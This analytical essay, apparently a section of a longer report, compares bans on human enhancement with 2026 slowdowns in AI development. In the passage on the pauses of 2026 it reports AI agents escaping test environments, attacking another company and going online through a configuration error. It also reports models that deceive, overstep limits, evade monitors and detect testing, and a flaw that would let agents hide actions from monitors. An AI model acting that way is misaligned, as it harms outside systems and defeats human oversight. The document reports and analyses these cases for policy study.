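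Some restraint is never recorded, as when a scientist quietly drops an idea, and some failures may also stay hidden. If the Soviet scientists had not defected and exposed their country's secret weapons program, people might now cite the biological weapons convention as a success.

No one knows how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty. Most of the cases also involve dangers that grow with the amount of the technology in use. AI Impacts gives the example of nuclear waste, which is about twice as bad with two power stations as with one. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a policy that worked as well as the one on nuclear power would still fail.

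The record is also short. The nuclear age is about eighty years old, and the Montreal Protocol is not yet forty. The Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, dates from 1925, but Italy broke it in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq did so in the 1980s. Japan kept out most foreign technology for longer, until foreign powers forced it to stop.

Even a ban with the 1% yearly risk of failure imagined earlier has a 61% chance of surviving fifty years. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance is 95%, so surviving fifty years is only weak evidence that a ban has the lower risk. Over five hundred years, the safer ban would still have about a 61% chance of surviving, while the other would almost certainly fail.

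## Have bans slowed human enhancement?

In March 2002 the American writers Gregory Stock and Francis Fukuyama spent a week arguing on the website of the magazine Reason over whether governments could restrain human enhancement. In that exchange, *The clone wars*, they made opposite predictions that people can now check.

Stock, who ran a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, thought that people would learn to modify themselves and that "No laws will stop this." Thousands of laboratories could select embryos, he said, and the work leaves no trail. He argued that the war on drugs had failed to keep people from harmful substances, so governments could not hope to withhold technologies that many people saw as beneficial. He also expected the rich to avoid bans by travelling. Germany treated genetic screening of embryos as a crime at the time, and Germans who could afford it went to Brussels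 or London.

Fukuyama, a political scientist, replied that rules against doping in sport don't always work either, and that this is no reason to abolish them. A ban on cloning would still serve its purpose if a few rich people had themselves cloned abroad. In *Gene Regime* (2002) he rejects both a free-for-all and bans on "wide swaths" of future technology, though he would ban reproductive cloning outright. Speaking about his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he said that governments should steer technology towards therapy and away from redesigning people. He wanted a new American agency to do this, with authority over privately funded research too, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?*

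Fukuyama and Stock disagreed less than they seemed to. Fukuyama conceded that no government could stop a technology that was safe, cheap, effective and highly desirable, and that it probably shouldn't try. Stock accepted some oversight to protect the child. Bans might still stop technologies that are dangerous, expensive or not much wanted, but it is unclear how long those technologies will stay that way.

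Fukuyama cited South Korea as proof that enforcing a ban on sex selection works, and Stock cited China as proof that it doesn't. Both countries had banned the practice, and both had far too many boys. Korea's sex ratio at birth returned to normal within a few years of the debate, while China's stayed lopsided for much longer. But demographers give much of the credit in Korea to a weakening preference for sons, which left fewer people for the law to restrain.

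### Cloning

In 1996 researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland put the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. They made 277 such eggs and got one lamb, Dolly. After they announced her birth in 1997, governments moved quickly to stop anyone from doing the same with people. The Council of Europe adopted a protocol against human cloning in 1998, Britain passed a ban in 2001, and dozens of other countries have bans.

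A worldwide treaty was harder to agree on. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty banning reproductive cloning, which is cloning to produce a child. Hardly any government wanted to defend reproductive cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain and others refused to accept. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Fukuyama had thought in 2002 that the world was moving rapidly towards a global ban.

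Even so, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company with ties to a UFO religion, announced one in December 2002 but never let independent scientists test the child.

Law can't be the whole explanation. The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, although some states ban it and the Food and Drug Administration says that anyone attempting it needs its permission.

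Medical risk explains the absence of human cloning better than bans do. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. Using cells from a fetus, they placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Using adult cells, which cloning an adult would require, they placed 181 embryos in 42 surrogates and got two babies that soon died. A doctor who got similar results in women would be in serious trouble in any country with a functioning medical board.

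Demand for human cloning is also weak. Stock himself said that a clone is only a delayed identical twin, and infertile couples can usually use donated eggs or sperm. Demand matters, because companies do clone pet dogs for owners who pay about $50,000 each.

Medical risk was probably the main deterrent to human cloning, since it applies even where no law bans cloning, and it also made the bans easy to pass. The laws then kept reputable clinics and investors away, so nobody got the practice that might have reduced the risk. But cloning is a poor test of whether governments can restrain enhancement, because a clone is no more capable than the original.

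### Editing embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. It comes closer to enhancement, and more countries have written rules about it. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found relevant policies in 96 of the 106 countries it surveyed. Seventy-five prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Of these, 70 ban it outright and five allow possible exceptions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. No country in the survey expressly permits it.

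That is a large number of documents, but Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explain in *Response to Levrier* that they classified the texts and did not try to predict what courts or legislatures would do with them. The type of document matters too. An older survey, *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, found bans in 29 of 39 countries, but four of the 29, including China, relied on guidelines instead of legislation.

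China's guidelines did not stop He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018. A third edited child was later born to another couple. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) describes him as still the only researcher known to have engineered embryos for implantation.

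The word "known" matters because the world learned about the twins while He Jiankui was preparing to publicise them himself. McCarthy's article describes a different kind of experiment, in which doctors at a leading Shanghai hospital edited a young girl's genes in a way that her descendants could not have inherited. She died, and the hospital's ethics board concluded that the treatment was definitely related to her death, but the public heard nothing until journalists reported it in July 2026. Since a prominent hospital was able to keep this quiet, a private clinic could probably hide the birth of a healthy gene-edited baby.

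Still, fear of punishment seems to have deterred at least one imitator. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and as far as anyone knows, he never did it.

Since December 2015, the US Congress has put a clause in its annual spending laws that forbids the FDA to consider any trial involving edited embryos. Nobody can legally run such a trial without the FDA's authorization, so the clause works as a ban, but it lapses if Congress doesn't renew it. A House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

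The same clause also blocks mitochondrial replacement, a treatment that one doctor had taken abroad before Congress passed the clause. Some women carry harmful mutations in the DNA of their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Doctors can move the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, and a daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children. In 2016 John Zhang, who ran a clinic in New York, revealed that he had helped a couple have a baby with this treatment by transferring the embryo in Mexico. The FDA later told him to stop marketing the procedure.

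Stock was right that patients would travel, but few did. Britain meanwhile took the course Fukuyama had recommended and steered the technology through regulation. In 2015 it legalised mitochondrial replacement for serious disease, with a regulator approving each case. Progress was slow, and doctors in Newcastle did not report the first eight births until 2025.

### The companies founded since 2025

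In May 2025, two scientific societies and an industry group for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their reasons were commercial as well as ethical, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the business of treating living patients.

Other investors were less cautious. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups that were considering embryo editing in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. According to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026), Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics, which says it will do only research, and only in the United States.

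NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin's New York laboratory that September. Its scientists use stem cells from donated embryos to test whether editing tools can correct mutations that cause disease. Tie calls one of the experiments "the very first step". Origin is obeying the ban for now, but she hopes the results will eventually persuade Congress to lift it.

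It is hard to say how long the bans have delayed human enhancement. Scientists first edited human embryos in 2015. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who worked on embryo editing, told Undark that for years he had seen no sign of anyone wanting to use it clinically, and that several companies then appeared in 2025. Commercial interest therefore stayed low for about a decade, partly because the tools were crude. Even now, with more precise tools, NPR reports that most scientists consider it too early to try to create a baby from an edited embryo.

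A cautious clinic would therefore probably not be offering edited babies in 2026 even if every country allowed them, though He Jiankui's case suggests that a reckless one might. The bans have most likely prevented some early, dangerous attempts, but their effect on safe editing is much less certain. They may also have slowed the research that could make editing safe, since 23 of the countries in Baylis and colleagues' survey prohibit even laboratory experiments on edited embryos.

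Officially, all of this work is aimed at disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that he doesn't believe the companies and thinks their real aim is to improve babies. Tie denies this. Whatever their motives, editing for intelligence is well beyond present technology, because the trait depends on thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects.

### Choosing among embryos

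Parents can already try to select for intelligence without editing genes. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and give it a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents can then choose to implant the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain over picking at random is roughly

expected gain in IQ points = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

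Here n is the number of embryos, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. R² is the share of the population's variance in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because the variance in scores among embryos from the same parents is only about half that among unrelated people.

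With ten embryos and an R² of 5%, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.6 points. The table shows that the gain depends heavily on the score and that extra embryos add little.

| Embryos | R² = 5% | R² = 10% | R² = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 |

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) reported slightly lower figures, based on embryos simulated from the DNA of real people. With a score that explained 4.3% of the variance, the gain was about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the typical number from one round of IVF.

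In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev instead estimates that a standard score could never explain more than 14% of the variance within families, which would give a gain of about 6 IQ points with ten embryos. He notes that when someone retakes an IQ test after thirty days, the two results differ by 8 points on average. The American company Heliospect has reportedly told customers to expect a gain of more than six points. At an R² of 5%, the formula gives nearly that only for couples with a hundred embryos, and hardly any couples get that many.

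Real gains are probably smaller. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the group behind the 2019 study, gives several reasons:

- Scores predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Part of what a score picks up is ancestry and the home that the parents provide, and all of a couple's embryos share those. If only half of a 5% R² survived within a family, ten embryos would give 2.6 points instead of 3.6.
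- The scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry.
- Older women produce fewer viable embryos, and the best-scoring embryo may not lead to a birth.
- Parents usually care about more than one trait. Each extra trait they select for leaves less room to select for intelligence.
- Couples tend to resemble each other, which can make their embryos more alike.

Chance also outweighs selection for any one child. Karavani and colleagues give an optimistic example in which average parents choose from ten embryos using a score three times as good as the one above. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below average. They also studied large families with adult children, and the child with the best score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

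None of this has stopped companies from selling the service. Genomic Prediction was offering scores for disease risk by 2019, and the American company Orchid followed in 2023. Nucleus and Herasight now offer predictions of IQ as well. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) expects the practice to grow because parents want desirable traits. He suggests that governments consider prohibiting it, perhaps with a later exception for serious diseases that appear late in life.

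Few governments have banned polygenic embryo screening. It is legal in the United States, and the main resistance comes from doctors. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* cites several warnings from professional societies that the screening isn't ready for clinics. Those warnings keep it out of standard care, but they don't bind companies that sell directly to parents.

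Britain allows embryo screening only to avoid serious disease, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. Patients there have reportedly got round the rule by asking their clinic for the embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company. This is worse for the regulator than anything Stock described, because patients don't have to travel. Germany legalised embryo testing for serious hereditary disease in 2011. So Stock's prediction has held up best for embryo selection, the technology that is safest for the child, easiest to obtain and least effective.

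### Brain implants

Ordinary medical regulation holds back brain implants, without any special law against enhancement. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission before it tests an implant in people, and the agency weighs the risk of surgery against the expected benefit. A paralysed person has a lot to gain from being able to control a computer, but a trial in healthy people would be hard to justify because they would gain little, such as slightly faster typing. Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted its first device in January 2024, in a man with paralysed limbs.

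This barrier could weaken without any change in the law. American doctors may generally use an approved device for purposes the FDA never reviewed, so a surgeon could one day give a healthy customer an implant approved for paralysis. Regulators also accept some surgical risk for people who aren't ill, as with breast implants. The main remaining obstacle would be the lack of an implant that does something a phone can't.

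### Why enhancement is easier to delay than AI

Each round of genetic enhancement takes a human generation. If parents gained 3.6 points every time and had children at thirty, their descendants would need about 125 years to gain 15 points, assuming the gains add up in full. If a government took a decade to notice a problem with embryo selection, only a third of a generation would have passed. AI companies, by contrast, release new flagship models several times a year.

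The effect on a whole country would also be very small at first. Undark reports that IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023. If each of those babies had gained 3.6 IQ points, the average IQ of all babies born that year would have risen by less than a tenth of a point. A few rich people going abroad might therefore defeat a ban meant to protect the individual child, but they would not defeat one meant to prevent succession.

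Human enhancement also requires a patient to carry the pregnancy or undergo surgery, and a doctor whose licence can be revoked. Governments were inspecting clinics and punishing reckless doctors long before embryo editing was possible, whereas they have had to design controls on AI almost from scratch.

Investors can make money early by charging the parents, but an army or an employer has to wait about twenty years for any benefit. This delay removes most of the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes.

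A technique now under study could remove some of this protection. Scientists have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells. If they could do the same with human cells, a laboratory could create embryos, pick the best, make new eggs and sperm from their cells, and repeat the process several times without waiting for anyone to grow up. This might fit a century of selection into a few years, although the final child would still need two decades to become an adult. For governments that want to slow the genetic route, this technique is probably a bigger concern than the embryo scores sold today.

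Private demand is the most immediate pressure against the bans, and much of it is easy to sympathize with. NPR interviewed Nicole Ezra, who had most of her large intestine removed at thirteen because of an inherited condition that leads to cancer. She and her husband have invested in Origin and given it three of their embryos. Others want more than healthy children. Undark reported clear interest in engineering smarter and stronger humans at a June 2025 conference in Berkeley, where about a hundred people discussed reproductive technology.

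Permissive countries matter more if editing turns out to be cheap. Lucas Harrington, a founder of Preventive, has put the cost at as little as a few thousand dollars. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who advises governments and companies, told NPR that she is very concerned about "genome-editing tourism".

Rivalry between states is harder to judge. In the 2002 debate, Fukuyama cited a scenario from Stock's book in which China enhances its people and other nations feel they have to follow. No government is known to have such a programme. The Bulgarian news site Vesti, relaying a New York Times profile from January 2026, reports that He Jiankui has no passport but lives in a research park with government support, and says he has been offered a job at a state-funded medical academy. One American scholar who knows him thinks China sees him as a potential asset. He Jiankui says that he now experiments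 only on mice, and that any scientist who edits embryos to raise IQ should go to prison.

A state that started such a programme would gain little for twenty years, so its rivals would have less reason to panic than in an AI race. But they would also need twenty years to catch up, so a government that believed the gains would be large might not want to wait.

The main weakness of the present bans is their heavy reliance on safety. IVF alarmed many people when the first child conceived that way was born in 1978, but she was healthy, and more than ten million others have been born since. If a few edited children grow up healthy, the best argument for the bans will lose much of its force, and editing will be closer to the kind of technology that Fukuyama said no government could stop.

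## What has slowed AI development so far, and by how much?

No country forbids companies to train a more capable AI model, though dozens forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Most slowdowns in AI have come from companies pausing their own work, usually after one of their models did something alarming. Governments have added rules on safety and disclosure, and the United States has limited which chips China can buy.

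These measures delay different things. A company that stops training a model delays the capability itself. If it finishes the model but doesn't release it, it delays customers' access, though its own staff may keep using it. Export controls slow the country they target, but may have no effect on the world's most capable models if another country builds them.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, a swarm of its agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI stopped some of its training in response, according to Fortune (2026).

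A second reason to slow down came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's safety rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if nobody plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

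In September another model escaped during training. It used a configuration error to get online from an environment that should have had no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It then contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India dates the escape to 20 September, and training resumed on 1 October, so this pause lasted at most eleven days.

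OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its limits to finish a task.

Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems too. In a post on 31 August, the company said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

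The details of OpenAI's August measures in this table come from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
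| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, in September | Eleven days at most |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of one model | Not disclosed |

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company has announced a general halt since then. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days for its replacement. Training was probably delayed much less, because OpenAI was presumably working on GPT-6.2 for some of that time.

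OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 came out, says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases but doesn't say by how much.

The gap between training and release may grow. More than two dozen people told Mills about internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, where some employees want to keep the strongest models inside the company and others want to stop training new ones. Only stopping training would delay more capable models. Keeping them internal might even speed up development, since the company's researchers would have better tools than anyone else. It also gives outsiders limited protection, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released either.

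Outsiders can't easily check why a company has paused. Some online commenters suspect that a "safety pause" could be an excuse for a disappointing training run, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 2026). That is possible, but OpenAI had good reasons not to invent a delay. Some of its investors were already unhappy that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. Bloomberg's analysts add that delay costs a company more when its rivals already sell comparable models (經濟通, *彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本*, 2026).

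### What a two-week stop is worth

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and the best model's score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. If every leading company had stopped all its work for two weeks, the best score would afterwards have been lower than otherwise by about

15 × 14/365 ≈ 0.58 points

or 0.54 points at the slower rate. That is very little. Epoch's figure for a single model, OpenAI's o1, changed from 142.3 to 142.7 between two editions of its tables. So even a complete worldwide stop of this length would be hard to distinguish from a routine revision.

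The August pause covered only one kind of training at one company. OpenAI said in a September statement that it "did not halt all research", and the other companies carried on. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, so a delay at OpenAI doesn't affect it while another company's model is ahead.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the paused work accounted for half of OpenAI's progress and that OpenAI had an even chance of holding the top score when the delayed model came out. The expected reduction in the best score would then be a quarter of 0.58, or about 0.15 points.

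Even that may be too high, because a company can lose two weeks of training without releasing the model any later if the model would have had to wait for safety tests anyway. Companies also release models only every few months, so outsiders can't detect a two-week delay without knowing the original date. According to the yicai report, Sam Altman still expected new models soon after the August pause and thought the pause would affect later ones. Anyone looking for its effect would therefore have to examine later models, whose planned release dates OpenAI never published.

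OpenAI's new monitoring could delay its work more than the pause did. Automated systems now monitor its models during training and testing, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that monitored everything this way would need about 20% more computing power to do the same work.

Epoch has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. At fourfold growth, a company makes up a factor of 1.2 in ln(1.2)/ln(4) = 0.13 years, or about seven weeks. It would stay that far behind where it would otherwise have been for as long as the monitoring continued. The true delay is shorter, since pre-training involves little of the activity that OpenAI monitors. But an everyday safety measure that few people notice could easily delay a company more than a two-week pause that made headlines.

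### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

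The new policy resembles the leading team's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where that team is only as careful as its lead allows. The leading AI models are nearly tied, so Anthropic's condition for pausing may rarely hold.

Even so, Anthropic paused some of its work six months after dropping the promise. So far, alarming incidents have predicted pauses better than written commitments. It is somewhat reassuring that the companies are willing to stop, but they tend to do so after something has gone wrong. OpenAI was able to repair its systems after the attack on Hugging Face, but if a much more capable system escaped and gained control of important resources, there might be no chance to pause afterwards.

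Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding back GPT-6.1 but thinks a private company shouldn't make that decision. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to make some of these decisions together. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he proposes capability limits that no leading company would cross until it could monitor its models well enough. So far this is only a proposal.

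### What the laws require

None of the main AI laws in Europe, California or New York sets a ceiling on how capable a model may be.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that does all this may train a model of any size. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This could delay a release there, but the developer could still sell the model elsewhere.

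The EU has also delayed parts of its AI law. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the law's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, would now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

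Earlier bills in both states went further. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar clause in 2025, but the final law left it out. Both clauses mainly restricted release, so a company could still have trained a dangerous model and kept it.

California's law gives some force to voluntary promises. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law.

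OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the European and Californian laws, says that OpenAI's internal rules sometimes require more than the laws do. OpenAI was following those internal rules when it slowed down Astra. The laws have probably taken up some staff time at AI companies, but there is no good evidence that they have delayed a leading model by even a week.

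The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. California's law covers less in some respects, but a company that ignores it can be fined. The Associated Press and Forbes report that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might find a problem that persuades a company to pause, but the accord does not limit training or release.

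### Chips for China

American export controls are the clearest attempt by a government to slow AI development, though only in some other countries. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a single Dutch company sells the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Because there are so few suppliers, the United States and its allies can cut off a whole country's access to the chips.

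A Chinese company with fewer or weaker chips can train a smaller model, take longer, or find a more efficient method. At first it could also buy the H800, which Nvidia designed to fit the rules as a version of its best chip with slower connections between chips. The United States extended the rules to cover the H800 in October 2023. DeepSeek has said it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the basis for the R1 model that made the company famous.

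The policy has changed direction several times since then. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it agreed to allow them again. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

Smuggling also weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between ten thousand and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had shut down a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

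Epoch measures China's lag behind the United States by how long Chinese models take to match the best American score on its index. Since 2023 the lag has averaged about seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, at four to eight months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the two figures are related, but the institute's figure doesn't directly compare countries.

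Both estimates cover only models that companies have released. If American companies are holding back much stronger ones, as Mills's sources say, the gap in what each country can build may be larger.

Neither estimate shows how much delay the controls have caused, because China might have been behind anyway. The gap is also shorter than the difference in computing power alone would suggest. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power is about 20 months behind on that measure. A seven-month gap would mean that the company had made up most of the difference by copying ideas, using chips more efficiently or training on the outputs of American models.

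Chinese developers do feel the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls probably explain some of the seven months, but nobody can reliably say whether they account for one month or six.

The export controls have probably not delayed the world's most capable models, since American companies build them. They may have brought those models forward slightly, because chip factories have been working near their limits and some of the chips that China couldn't buy probably went to American data centres.

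The controls could ease the race between the two countries or intensify it. The best safety argument for them is that a larger lead would give American companies more room to be careful, but the leader may use its lead to go faster. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build a chip industry that the United States can't cut off, which would weaken any later controls. In 2024 China set up its largest chip fund so far, worth about $47 billion, although it had been subsidising the industry for years before the controls began. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants a permanent advantage, they will be slower to trust it in an assurance game.

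### Does delay lead to a sudden jump?

People who oppose a pause often argue that it would make later progress more abrupt. Chips would accumulate, unused for large training runs, and companies could train far larger models as soon as the pause ended. This stored-up capacity is called a hardware overhang.

The longer a pause in AI development lasts, the more computing power can build up before it ends. If the computing power available to a company grows fourfold a year, the company will have about 5% more after a two-week pause, which hardly matters, but four times as much after a year-long pause.

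If progress depended only on computing power, a company could train the model it would have had anyway soon after a one-year pause ended. Epoch's index might then rise 15 points in a few months instead of a year, eliminating most of the delay. If half of progress came from research, and research had also stopped during the pause, the index would jump about 7.5 points and half a year of the delay would remain.

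A pause that stopped large training runs but let research continue would be more vulnerable to this objection, because researchers would keep improving their methods while chips accumulated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

Figures that OpenAI published in November give some reason to fear a sudden jump in AI abilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) measures progress by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In the scores reported by the Free Press Journal, where lower is better, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began solving one long-standing mathematics problem after another once OpenAI had upgraded it. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI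 doesn't know what they will be. A company that suddenly had four times the computing power might pass several of these levels before anyone had tested for the new abilities at the first.

The best historical evidence comes from the early 2010s. Neural networks had been out of fashion for years while video games drove the development of powerful graphics chips. The network that revived the field in 2012 ran on two gaming cards. Over the next six years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every 3.4 months, according to an analysis by OpenAI, while chips improved far more slowly. Researchers were catching up with hardware that already existed, but they started out using very little of it. Today's companies already use enormous numbers of chips, so they have less room to grow by using more of the existing hardware.

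The pauses of 2026 were too short to test the objection. OpenAI's progress in pre-training accelerated steeply that year, but an overhang from a two-week pause could not explain this. The company mainly credits long-term investment in research and computing power, with some help from automation. The acceleration suggests that the pauses did little to slow OpenAI's underlying progress.

The objection also assumes that companies would keep buying chips. They buy chips because they expect to sell the results, so a long pause that investors took seriously would reduce orders, and the chips already in use would become outdated. A short or unexpected pause would not have this effect, since builders would keep finishing data centres that companies had already paid for. The danger is probably greatest for a pause of a year or two that everyone expects to end on schedule.

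Defenders of delay reply that it gives people time to make AI safer, and OpenAI did use its pauses for this. In August it isolated risky work from the internet and began requiring monitoring for more of its training and testing. If the monitoring flags a serious breach and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the work.

The August repairs didn't prevent the September escape. During the September pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences, and they found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed those flaws and now trains its most advanced models with no internet access. This is decent evidence that even a short pause can improve security. However, METR and Redwood Research, two outside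 groups that reviewed OpenAI's systems, said in October that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had found.

There is less evidence that short pauses produce models that people can trust. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, an older OpenAI model tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so the two-week pause in August can't explain much of the difference.

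GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed the cancelled GPT-6.1, was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra either. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was better at evading monitoring in some of them and showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. Holding back GPT-6.1 therefore seems to have kept a worse model from the public without solving the underlying problem. Pachocki himself doubts that safety research will keep up with the fastest possible progress in pre-training.

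Governments and outside inspectors could also use extra time, but they need more than the two weeks that is enough to fix a server. Legislatures rarely work that fast. California passed its law almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and New York's will not take effect until more than four years after that release. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI was a pilot, but it found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. With a few more years, such reviews might become routine inspections with legal force.

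## Could states agree to halt superintelligence, and check that others comply?

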